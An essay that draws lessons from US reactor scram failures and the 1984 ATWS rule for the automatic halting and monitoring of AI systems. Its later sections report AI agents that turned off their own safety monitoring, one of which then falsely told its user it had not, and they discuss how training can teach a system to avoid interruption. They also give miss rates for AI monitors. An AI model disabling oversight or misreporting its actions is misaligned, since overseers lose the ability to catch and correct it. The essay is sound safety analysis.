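Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey is a Westinghouse pressurized water reactor, so its control rods fall when either of two trip breakers opens. On February 22, 1983, an automatic trip signal reached both breakers and neither opened. Operators tripped the reactor by hand without realizing the automatic trip had failed, and they restarted it two days later. On February 25, the water level in a steam generator fell too low during startup, and both breakers failed again. Operators tripped the reactor 25 to 30 seconds later. NRC inspectors discovered the February 22 failure on February 26.

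The fault was in the mechanism that should open each breaker when its holding coil loses current. According to Lochbaum, improper lubrication had left it sticky, and workers had swapped parts between breakers although the parts differed slightly in size. *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*, a history of the failure, also lists excessive wear, the lack of an adequate preventive maintenance program, and too little attention to the manufacturer's information. The second breaker failed as a backup because poor maintenance had affected both.

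The manual scrams worked because the operators' switch also sent current to a second coil in each breaker, which opened the breaker. The automatic signal did not use that coil at the time. Because the manual trip shut the reactor down normally, the staff could easily overlook the failed automatic trip on February 22.

Salem's operators acted in time, but they could have had little time to spare under worse conditions. NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) cites calculations that, if nobody acted, a failure to scram would overstress the cooling system in 100 seconds at Westinghouse plants, 70 at Babcock and Wilcox plants and 47 at Combustion Engineering plants. Salem was in less danger than these figures suggest because it was at low power, with plenty of water in its steam generators.

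### What the NRC required

In July 1983, the NRC told Westinghouse and Babcock and Wilcox plants in Generic Letter 83-28 to connect the automatic trip signal to the second coil. Combustion Engineering plants already had this connection. Plants also had to improve breaker maintenance and testing, and to review each unplanned trip before restarting to establish what had happened and whether the equipment had worked. Such a review could have revealed the first Salem failure before the second occurred.

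The broader rule on failures to scram, 10 CFR 50.62, followed in June 1984 after about 15 years of argument. In 1969 a consultant to the government's reactor safety committee had warned that a common-cause failure could prevent a scram. A reactor at Kahl in Germany had already failed to scram in 1963, and another failed at Hanford in Washington State in 1970. Even so, a 1977 article in the journal of the Electric Power Research Institute called the issue a "nonproblem." According to Lochbaum, estimates of the yearly failure rate in the 1970s ranged from one in a thousand to less than one in ten million.

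The 1984 rule required plants to have equipment, independent of the main trip system, that could limit the damage if a scram failed.

| Reactor type | Equipment the rule required |
|---|---|
| All pressurized water reactors | Separate controls that start auxiliary feedwater and shut down the turbine |
| Babcock and Wilcox, Combustion Engineering | The same controls, plus a second scram system |
| Boiling water reactors | A second way to trigger rod insertion, automatic shutdown of the recirculation pumps, and enough capacity to inject boron |

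In a pressurized water reactor that loses its main feedwater and fails to scram, the steam generators can boil dry in less than two minutes. They can then no longer remove heat from the reactor coolant, and its pressure rises very quickly. Shutting down the turbine makes the remaining water last longer, and auxiliary feedwater adds more. The warming coolant also slows the chain reaction, but early in the fuel's life this effect may be too weak to keep the pressure below 3,200 pounds per square inch. The NRC assumed that above that pressure, the valves needed to inject boron might no longer work.

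When the NRC wrote the rule, it estimated that Babcock and Wilcox and Combustion Engineering plants could spend up to half of each fuel cycle in this unfavorable condition, compared with 1 to 10 percent for Westinghouse plants. It therefore required a second scram system only at the first two types of plant. In 2003, NRC staff warned that longer fuel cycles and higher power could lengthen the unfavorable period.

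Boiling water reactors depend more on their operators. Stopping the recirculation pumps reduces power, but at most plants an operator must still start the boron injection. The NRC estimated that operators would have about 2 minutes to do so if steam could no longer reach the condenser, and 17 minutes otherwise. Plants' own risk studies put the chance that operators would fail to start the injection at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2, although the plants had similar designs, procedures and training.

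Operators at Nine Mile Point Unit 2 in New York had to use these procedures in 1991 after a power failure disabled the rod position displays. The rods had gone in, but the crew could not confirm it. While following the procedures, they did not anticipate that lowering the reactor's pressure would let pumps inject cold water. The mistake did no harm because the rods were in, but it could have caused a dangerous surge in power if they had been out.

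Along with the rule, the commission recommended a program to keep the trip system reliable and a reduction in automatic scrams. Scram reduction was therefore partly a safety measure against failures to scram. Industry representatives had just promised to find and correct the root cause of every automatic trip, and to aim for an average of three trips per plant in 1985 at plants more than three years old.

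### How much did the rule help?

In their 2003 review, NRC staff compared the risk they had expected after the rule with later estimates. They calculated this risk by multiplying the yearly number of automatic scrams by the chance that the protection system would fail and the chance that the backup measures would fail to prevent serious damage. Their goal was no more than 10 cases of such damage per million reactor-years.

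| Reactor make | Expected events per million reactor-years | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 5.8 | 0.50 |
| General Electric | 12 | 1.0 |
| Combustion Engineering | 22 | 0.28 |
| Babcock and Wilcox | 22 | 0.13 |

Automatic scrams fell from about four per reactor per year to 0.5, which by itself cut the risk by a factor of eight. This explains most of the roughly twelvefold improvement at Westinghouse and General Electric plants. Better estimates of protection system reliability explain the rest of that improvement, and much of the larger improvement at plants built by the other two manufacturers.

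The staff inferred that the new backup equipment reduced risk less than the fall in scrams did. Their comparison can't show this, because the expected figures already assumed that plants had installed the equipment. To measure the equipment's contribution, the staff would have had to compare plants with and without it.

Lochbaum argues that the rule came too late to matter much, because orders issued after Browns Ferry and Salem had already improved the scram equipment. Lochbaum also says the NRC credited the rule with a decline in scrams that would have happened anyway. The point about the decline is persuasive, since the scram rate was falling before 1984. But it does not show that the backup equipment is worthless, because that equipment matters only if a reactor fails to scram, and no such failure has occurred to test it.

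The equipment added few needless scrams, fewer than the NRC had assumed. Largely for that reason, the industry spent about $166 million on it, less than half the $354 million the agency had expected.

### How often would a scram fail?

Complete failures are so rare that analysts estimate their frequency from the failures of individual parts. Eide and colleagues reviewed about 7,000 reports from 1984 to 1995 for their study of General Electric's protection system. They picked out failures that would have stopped a part from doing its safety job and compared them with the number of times the part had to work, mostly in tests. They then used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would prevent a scram, to calculate the chance that the whole system would fail.

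A scram counted as failed if at least a third of the rods did not insert. The first scram attempt at Browns Ferry would meet that definition, because 41 percent of the rods did not fully insert.

Similar studies cover the other makes, including NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary*, which both use data from 1984 to 1998. The table gives expected failures per million demands. The last column assumes that operators who see the need for a scram fail to start one about 1 time in 100.

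| Design | Automatic trip only | 90 percent range | With operators as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 22 | 5.8–57 | About 5 |
| Combustion Engineering (four versions) | 6.5–7.5 | 1.2–19 | 1.6–5.7 |
| General Electric | 5.8 | 1.8–14 | 2.6 |
| Babcock and Wilcox, Davis-Besse plant | 1.6 | 0.26–4.8 | 0.84 |
| Babcock and Wilcox, other plants | 0.78 | 0.13–2.4 | 0.009 |

Operators help less at General Electric plants because a manual scram uses many of the same valves as an automatic one. At most Babcock and Wilcox plants, a second set of electronics releases a separate group of rods, which helps explain the low estimates of shutdown failure there.

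Common-cause failures account for 95 percent or more of the estimated risk in every design. The most serious one in the General Electric data occurred in 1984, when unsuitable seat material affected all of the small valves that release air to start a scram. Two similar but less widespread problems followed in 1994. According to Eide and colleagues, required tests of a tenth of each plant's rods every four months caught such problems before they became complete failures.

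None of the studies found that the equipment became less reliable as scrams declined. For General Electric plants, the rates of component failures and common-cause failures were generally flat. For Combustion Engineering plants, both fell significantly. Babcock and Wilcox plants had too few failures to show a trend, but common-cause failures fell across pressurized water reactors as a whole. The breaker problems of the early 1980s, such as dirt and poor lubrication, were no longer evident in the Combustion Engineering or Babcock and Wilcox data. However, the NRC's 2003 review noted that circuit breaker problems still occurred in the industry.

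### Should Salem and Browns Ferry count?

The estimates above leave out both major failures because the data start in 1984. NRC staff also made a simpler calculation that included those failures and every scram and system test through 1995.

| Reactors | Failures | Demands | Failures per million | Component estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 1 | 10,182 | 98 | 21 |
| Boiling water reactors | 1 | 8,119 | 120 | 5.8 |

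The simple count gives a failure rate about 5 times as high as the component estimate for Westinghouse plants, and about 20 times as high for boiling water reactors. Counting the two failures at Salem separately would make the Westinghouse rate even higher.

Leaving out the old failures is reasonable if plants have corrected their causes. Eide and colleagues found that problems with the discharge volume now contribute less than 1 percent of the risk at General Electric plants. But a fault tree includes only the failures that analysts think of, and the next serious failure may have a cause they missed. The true failure rate could therefore be well above the component estimates.

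The General Electric model also relies on two backup valves whose reliability nobody had measured. These valves can release the air that holds back a scram if the main valves do not. Plants did not have to report failures of the backup valves, so Eide and colleagues assumed that they were as reliable as the main ones and that plants tested them every 18 months, and advised checking both assumptions. They based their model on Peach Bottom Unit 2, one of the reactors where wrong parts had disabled the backup valves in 1980.

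### What is known since the 1990s

The NRC's 2003 review found no complete failure of a US protection system since 1984, and none appears to have occurred after the review. There have been partial failures. At Diablo Canyon in 2002, the low-water trip did not act at its setpoint. In some pressurized water reactors, control rods have fallen slowly or stopped before reaching the bottom because fuel assemblies had bent after long use. The NRC had not considered this problem when it wrote the 1984 rule.

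The fleet-wide reliability studies of the reactor protection system, which performs the scram, use data from no later than 1998. *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Analysis and Trend Summary* (Ma, 2024) lists eight safety systems whose reliability Idaho National Laboratory regularly re-estimates, and the reactor protection system is not among them. The eight include auxiliary feedwater and emergency power, which help cool the reactor after a scram and both became more reliable between 2013 and 2022. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) extended the emergency power estimates through 2024.

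Eide's *Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability* (2016) reports 1998–2015 data on Westinghouse electronics. The cards that perform the voting failed about one-eighth as often per demand as in the earlier study. One type of processor in the Eagle-21 equipment seemed to fail six times as often, but Eide cautions that the two studies classified failures differently.

The record is more encouraging for the cards that hold the trip breakers closed. When NRC staff examined these cards in the 1980s, they knew of five dangerous failures in about 90 reactor-years. Eide found the equivalent of one in 810 reactor-years, a rate about 45 times lower. The ratio is very uncertain because there were so few failures, but we would expect an improvement after Westinghouse added the fuse link. The improvement matters because these cards accounted for nearly half of the risk in the earlier estimate.

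Eide found no actual common-cause failures in Eagle-21 equipment, but did find two incidents that could have become common-cause failures. In one, technicians had used the wrong instrument to calibrate channels that measure the pressurizer's water level. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) explain in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that the reliability of digital equipment is still hard to estimate, partly because plants have limited experience with it and classify its failures inconsistently.

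### Fewer scrams provide less evidence

Every scram is also a test of the shutdown equipment, so reducing scrams has a statistical cost. If the chance of failure is p, the chance of n successful scrams in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest value of p that is still consistent with a perfect record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this expression equal to 0.05:

p ≈ 3/n.

There were about 500 scrams in 1983. A year with that many scrams and no failures of the shutdown equipment would show that the chance of failure was below about 0.6 percent. With the smaller number of scrams in a recent year, having no failures would show only that the chance was below about 7 percent.

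Neither limit comes close to testing the component estimates. Confirming Westinghouse's 22 failures per million would take about 136,000 scrams without a failure. That would have taken the whole fleet more than 270 years at the 1983 rate and would take about 3,300 years now. Eide and colleagues had this problem with their General Electric data, which contained 1,277 scrams and no failures. A standard formula that adds half a failure to such a record gives

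0.5 ÷ 1,278 ≈ 390 failures per million,

or 67 times their component estimate. They considered this figure too high and based their main result on the component data instead.

Real scrams were never frequent enough to prove that the shutdown system was as reliable as analysts believed, but they could reveal that it had badly degraded. In 1983, an average reactor scrammed about every eight weeks, and the old Westinghouse rules required a test of each trip breaker every two months. If staff checked the results of each scram, they had about 12 chances a year to find a stuck breaker. They now have between three and four chances a year, with 0.44 scrams a year and tests every four months.

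Tests can replace much of the lost evidence. Real scrams revealed only two of the component failures in the Combustion Engineering study and none of those in the Babcock and Wilcox study. Technicians found the rest during tests or routine inspections.

A test of one part may still miss a fault that appears only when the whole system operates. At Browns Ferry, inserting a single rod would have released little water, so that test probably would not have shown that the discharge volume lacked room for the water from all the rods. Each remaining scram is therefore worth examining closely, even when the reactor shuts down as expected.

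### Removing a backup in 2022

By 2022, some equipment installed under the 1984 rule had become hard to maintain. On March 23 of that year, the NRC exempted one plant from the requirement for a separate system to start auxiliary feedwater. Zoulis (2022) explains in *Expansion and Use of Risk-Informed Process for Evaluations* that the system had become unreliable and that its manufacturer no longer supported it or supplied parts. The plant kept its normal controls for starting auxiliary feedwater, its separate turbine trip and its second scram system.

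The NRC calculated the yearly chance of core damage in two cases. It was about 1 in 10 billion for the case where the plant loses its main feedwater and both scram systems fail. It was about 0.8 in 10 billion for the case where the main protection system fails and the second scram system works, but neither the normal controls nor the operators start auxiliary feedwater.

NRC staff nevertheless worried about losing a layer of protection. The rule had required a separate system because a fault that disabled the main protection system might also disable the normal controls for auxiliary feedwater. Under NRC guidance, a change must not significantly weaken the plant's layers of protection, but the guidance does not define "significantly." Reviewers had to use their judgment, and they debated the question at length before approving the exemption.

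The published risk figures are too small to take literally. They are valid only if several rare failures are nearly independent, and very low estimates have been wrong before. Lochbaum recounts that in the 1970s some people put the rate of failures to scram well below one in ten million reactor-years. By 1983, Browns Ferry and Salem had each had such a failure.

A more pessimistic calculation still favors the exemption. Suppose the plant has 0.44 disturbances a year, a tenth of which involve a loss of main feedwater, and its protection system fails 7.5 times per million demands. Suppose also that every such failure disables the normal feedwater controls and that operators never start the pumps by hand. The yearly chance of core damage is then

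0.44 × 0.1 × 7.5 in a million ≈ 0.3 in a million.

This is about 4,000 times the NRC's figure for the second case, but it is still below 1 in a million, a limit the agency has used for small changes. Losing an unreliable backup also adds less risk than losing a good one. So the exemption looks reasonable, provided the protection system is roughly as reliable as the old studies estimated.

The concern about layers of protection grows if many plants each remove several backups. The NRC granted this exemption through a faster review process for changes with very small effects on risk. Only 27 of the 93 operating reactors met the original conditions for using it, but the agency has since opened it to more plants and more kinds of changes. Plants have to track the combined effect of the changes they make this way.

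### Trips that people disable

None of the US failures described above involved anyone disabling a trip to keep a reactor running. Doing so would violate the plant's license, which requires a working protection system during operation, and plants must report when the system is inoperable. But anyone who deliberately disabled a trip would have a strong reason to hide it, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it never happens.

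In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl disabled a trip to keep the reactor running. The trip would have shut the reactor down when its last running turbine stopped. They blocked it so that they could repeat an experiment if the first attempt failed, rather than to keep producing electricity.

US plants can legally take some protection out of service. For example, technicians at General Electric plants generally bypass the measurement they are testing, while the other trips remain available. The NRC's 2003 review found that several pressurized water reactors routinely ran with some of the pressurizer's relief valves blocked. These valves would help limit the pressure if a scram failed, though they are not part of the protection system. NRC staff warned that these plants might have underestimated their risk. One plant that did assume a relief valve was out of service missed the NRC's goal for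 failures to scram.

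## What can be carried over to automatic halts of AI systems?

Companies that run AI systems also halt them automatically. Like a reactor trip, a halt can occur when it isn't needed, interrupting harmless work, or fail to occur when it is, letting harmful work continue.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to discuss AI governance. Many concern weapons, arms races or treaties, but one group covers domestic safety regulation, which is closer to scrams. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses across the economy, is hard to detect and develops unpredictably. Hatz replies that learning why a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself useful.

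In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) borrow the nuclear principle that safety should never depend on a single layer of protection. They also note that AI, unlike a reactor, is software, that its designs and failures vary more, and that the reliability of its safety mechanisms is harder to estimate. Applying the lessons of scram reduction to AI halts is our own inference, and these differences limit how many of those lessons carry over.

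### What an AI halt is

The simplest halt blocks an answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that looks for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe, a detector that uses little compute, monitors the model's internal activity as the model writes. It sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a classifier, a separate model trained to recognize harmful content. The system then uses both scores to determine whether to refuse.

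Other halts apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier actions beforehand and can block them individually. OpenAI has a monitor that can stop a whole conversation, but the company's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem.

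People can also suspend a service. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had not caught. The company then added tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

### How often are the halts wrong?

Anthropic's first published tests of auto mode measured both false blocks and misses. The system blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

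Later tests gave different miss rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study with 1,053 paid testers and a set of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much harder test, whose tasks deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The table compares the results, which come from different versions of auto mode.

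| Test | Dangerous or unauthorized actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 sessions with one dangerous command each | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| 142 unauthorized actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The ambiguous tasks also produced false halts for 19.8 percent of permitted actions. BestHub is a secondary source and the test was small, but the miss rate ranged from 5.7 to 81 percent, so it can't be interpreted without a description of the test.

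A low false-halt rate can still produce many false halts. Suppose a company runs ten million agent sessions a day and wrongly halts 0.1 percent of them, or 10,000. If 100 of the day's sessions are dangerous and the monitor misses 17 percent of those, it would correctly halt 83, so fewer than 1 percent of all halts would be correct. For half the halts to be correct, the false-halt rate would have to fall to about 1 in 120,000.

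Reviewing 10,000 false halts at five minutes each would take about 830 hours, or a day's work for roughly 100 people. US reactors would take more than 240 years to have that many scrams at their recent rate. The NRC can follow up every scram, but an AI company of this size would have to group similar halts or examine a sample.

Errors also accumulate within a session. If an agent takes 100 harmless actions and the classifier wrongly blocks each with a 0.4 percent chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false block is

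1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

### Fix the causes, and count both errors

Like nuclear plants, AI companies can prevent the problems that lead to halts. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. After training to improve this, the model kept to its instructions for longer. A halt that this training prevents is like an avoidable scram, because the monitor would have been right to act but the underlying problem was preventable.

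Preventing false halts also matters for protection, because people stop paying attention to frequent alarms. Claude Code originally prompted users to approve actions, and they approved 97 percent of the requests. In Anthropic's study, each tester received one dangerous command among ordinary ones. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent when they appeared after 50 or more requests.

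Some users turn the checks off altogether, which US reactor operators are not allowed to do with their protection. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. Fewer needless interruptions could give users less reason to turn the checks off, which would leave more sessions protected.

A falling number of halts is still weak evidence of safety. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) points out that a more capable system may be better at predicting which misbehavior people would detect, and may avoid only that. Fewer halts could then mean the danger has become harder to see. Companies therefore need to report missed halts separately from false ones, and say whether they are counting answers, actions or sessions.

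The latest system from Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05 percent of queries, compared with 0.38 percent for a system described in an earlier paper. But their own version of the earlier design refused 0.073 percent, and compared with that version, the latest system reduced refusals by only about a third. These figures include justified refusals, so they are not false-halt rates.

To check whether protection had suffered, the researchers paid people to attack both systems. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the old rate, the second test would be expected to find 3.7 weaknesses, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The results suggest that refusals fell without weakening protection, but are less convincing evidence that protection improved.

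Misses are harder to count in ordinary use because nobody knows how many sessions were dangerous. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure its miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

### Let people halt in good faith

INPO's warning that counting scrams could make operators hesitate also applies to anyone who can suspend an AI service. If a company blames an employee for a needless halt, employees may hesitate when a halt is necessary. Perez describes a similar problem with escalators. In February 2026, a man became trapped in one at a Boston-area station, and riders passed for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case cannot prove that the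 campaign worked, but reminding people that they may act costs little.

London's transit rules punish people who use an emergency system "without reasonable cause," which leaves room for honest mistakes. AI companies could adopt the same standard. They would also have to decide who may order a halt. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a way to stop, but Perez finds that it leaves unclear who may order one.

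OpenAI already treats an automatic halt as a reason to look more closely. Its *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users that a pause does not necessarily mean the agent made a mistake.

Training can change how an AI system responds to halts, a problem that reactors do not have. Perez cites work by Orseau and Armstrong showing that a system that learns from rewards can learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them. If a company scores every halted task as a failure during training, it may teach the model to avoid being halted. The company should therefore check what behavior its scoring rewards, just as the NRC had to consider what its scram count encouraged.

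### Limits without a physical basis

Nuclear engineers can check a relaxed trip limit against known physical limits, such as the pressure the cooling system can withstand, but AI companies have no agreed equivalent for a harmful answer or an agent's mistake.

In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 percent of conversations in a public collection, then measured how many attacks got through. This is a sensible way to compare classifiers, but it bases the threshold on how many refusals the company will accept. The reactor equivalent would be choosing a setpoint to allow a certain number of scrams a year and then checking which accidents the plant could survive.

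Their probe also uses something like the trip time delay. A single word fragment can produce a misleadingly high score, so the system averages scores over time. At the same refusal rate, averaging reduced the share of recorded attacks that succeeded. Westinghouse engineers could also calculate how long a reactor could safely wait, but nobody can do this for a harmful answer, because the damage depends on what the reader does with it.

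AI companies can still require evidence before they relax a limit. Before Anthropic made auto mode the default, it compared the classifier with the human approvals it would replace. Testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89 percent. This is good evidence that auto mode is safer than approving requests by habit. It is weaker evidence about careful reviewers, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

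Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of manual-approval sessions and 2.4 percent of auto-mode sessions. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

A company that relaxes a limit should also ask whether the old limit protected against unknown errors, as the original setpoint at Diablo Canyon did. AI companies understand their systems' failures less well than nuclear engineers do, so they have more reason to relax limits gradually and keep a way to reverse the changes.

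### Detectors that fail together

Auto mode first runs a quick check that errs toward blocking. If this check flags an action, the same model checks it again more carefully, and the system blocks the action only if the second check also flags it. This resembles two-out-of-two voting and, as expected, it wrongly blocks fewer actions but misses more that should be blocked than the first check would alone.

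| Auto mode | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes about 95 percent of the false blocks, but it lets through about 11 percent of the dangerous actions that the first check caught. Whether the second check is worth adding depends on how much harm those missed actions could do.

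Adding detectors helps less if they make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that two external classifiers agreed with each other more closely than a classifier agreed with the probe. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This supports using different kinds of detectors, as nuclear plants do when they measure both water level and pressure. But the researchers trained the probe and classifiers on similar data, so a gap in that data could affect them all.

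Anthropic's study suggests that even people and classifiers can share blind spots. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers caught only six of those, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands the classifier caught. If the errors had been independent, we would expect similar percentages. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognize. Letting either the tester or the classifier block a command would have raised the catch rate only from the classifier's 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent.

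Independent detectors also take more computing power to run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing needs during development. Before adding another detector, a company should measure how often it catches what the existing ones miss.

### Easy tests and few real demands

Some tests are easier to run on software than at a nuclear plant, where a technician testing a reactor channel usually has to trip or bypass it. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in the background on real traffic for a month and recorded what it would have refused. Anthropic's testers saw dangerous commands on their screens, but approving one did not run it. AI companies can therefore test a halt often without interrupting users or taking protection out of service.

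Background tests measure how often a system would halt, but they do not show how many dangerous cases it missed. Testing the detector may also not show whether the rest of the halt works, just as testing a reactor's pressure channel alone does not show whether the breakers open. OpenAI warns that its alert about a paused request confirms only that the system registered a block, not that the agent stopped. Companies also need to test the whole path from detection to halt occasionally, in a setting where a failure would do no damage.

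Real demands on a system that halts AI are scarce. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a monitor that covered tens of millions of OpenAI's internal agent interactions. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. This is encouraging, but it does not show how the monitor would perform in the most serious cases.

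AI companies can create artificial demands in large numbers, but these may not resemble real ones. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attacks using hidden instructions, and none of the attacks succeeded. By the 3/n rule, the success rate for such attacks is probably below about 0.4 percent. But the 720 attacks consisted of 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times, and if the repetitions added no new information, the limit would be about 4 percent. Real attackers could also invent methods that none of the scenarios included.

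A reactor's trip breakers may stay much the same for decades, so old records remain useful. AI companies replace their models far more often. Each new model may fail in different ways and needs new tests, even if the monitor has not changed.

### Reduce power before stopping

AI systems already have intermediate steps that resemble a runback. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and prompts it to find a safer approach. The agent stops and calls a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is available, the system ends the session.

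This greatly reduces the harm from false blocks. If they were independent, the chance of blocking all three of a particular set of harmless actions would be 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million. But a classifier that is wrong about what the user allowed will probably repeat the error, so the true chance is higher.

Another option is to reduce what a system can do. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so, according to Perez, it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on July 1, after training a classifier to block the weakness the government had cited. A more precise way to restrict access could have avoided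 the full halt.

A graded response is useful only if the system remains safe while it keeps running. An agent that is restricted but not stopped may try another route to the same goal, which a reactor does not do after a runback. An agent that has already done something dangerous may therefore need an immediate full stop.

Stopping an agent may not stop its effects. Perez compares this to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators have to follow steps in a set order because an abrupt stop can cause a release. An agent may leave behind scheduled tasks that are still running or instructions in other systems. These are the closest AI equivalent to decay heat, and companies need a procedure for finding and canceling them.

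Restarting after a halt also needs care. After Salem, US plants had to review each unplanned trip before restarting the reactor. OpenAI asks users to compare a paused agent's actions with what the users intended, and to leave the task stopped if they cannot tell whether it is safe to continue. Some conversations cannot be resumed.

### When an agent changes its own monitor

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. In the first, on October 3, an agent repairing a program turned off automatic alerts to the security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A user had earlier told the agent not to send messages while it searched a workplace chat system, and it treated this instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts.

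OpenAI discovered the other case on October 6. An agent moving a program had removed its monitoring to match the code it was using as a template, then falsely told the user it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol in the first case and GPT-6 Astra in the second. It adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

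OpenAI said the agents might simply have been too persistent in completing their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Their motive matters less for the design of a halt than the fact that both agents could change the monitoring meant to protect against their mistakes.

The largest difference from a nuclear plant is that an AI agent might edit its own protection system or give a false account of what happened. A reactor can do neither, although people disabled a trip at Chernobyl and poor maintenance disabled the breakers at Salem. Estimates of how often a detector fails by chance therefore leave out the important risk that the agent itself defeats the halt. Perez concludes that a halt must rely on controls the agent cannot change, such as a person's ability to revoke its access to accounts and tools.

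Reactor trip breakers open when they lose power. An AI company could similarly let an agent use its tools only while a separate monitor keeps sending a signal. If the agent or a software fault disabled the monitor, the agent would lose access to its tools. The company would also get false halts whenever the monitor broke down, so it would need a reliable monitor and a safe way to interrupt the agent's work.
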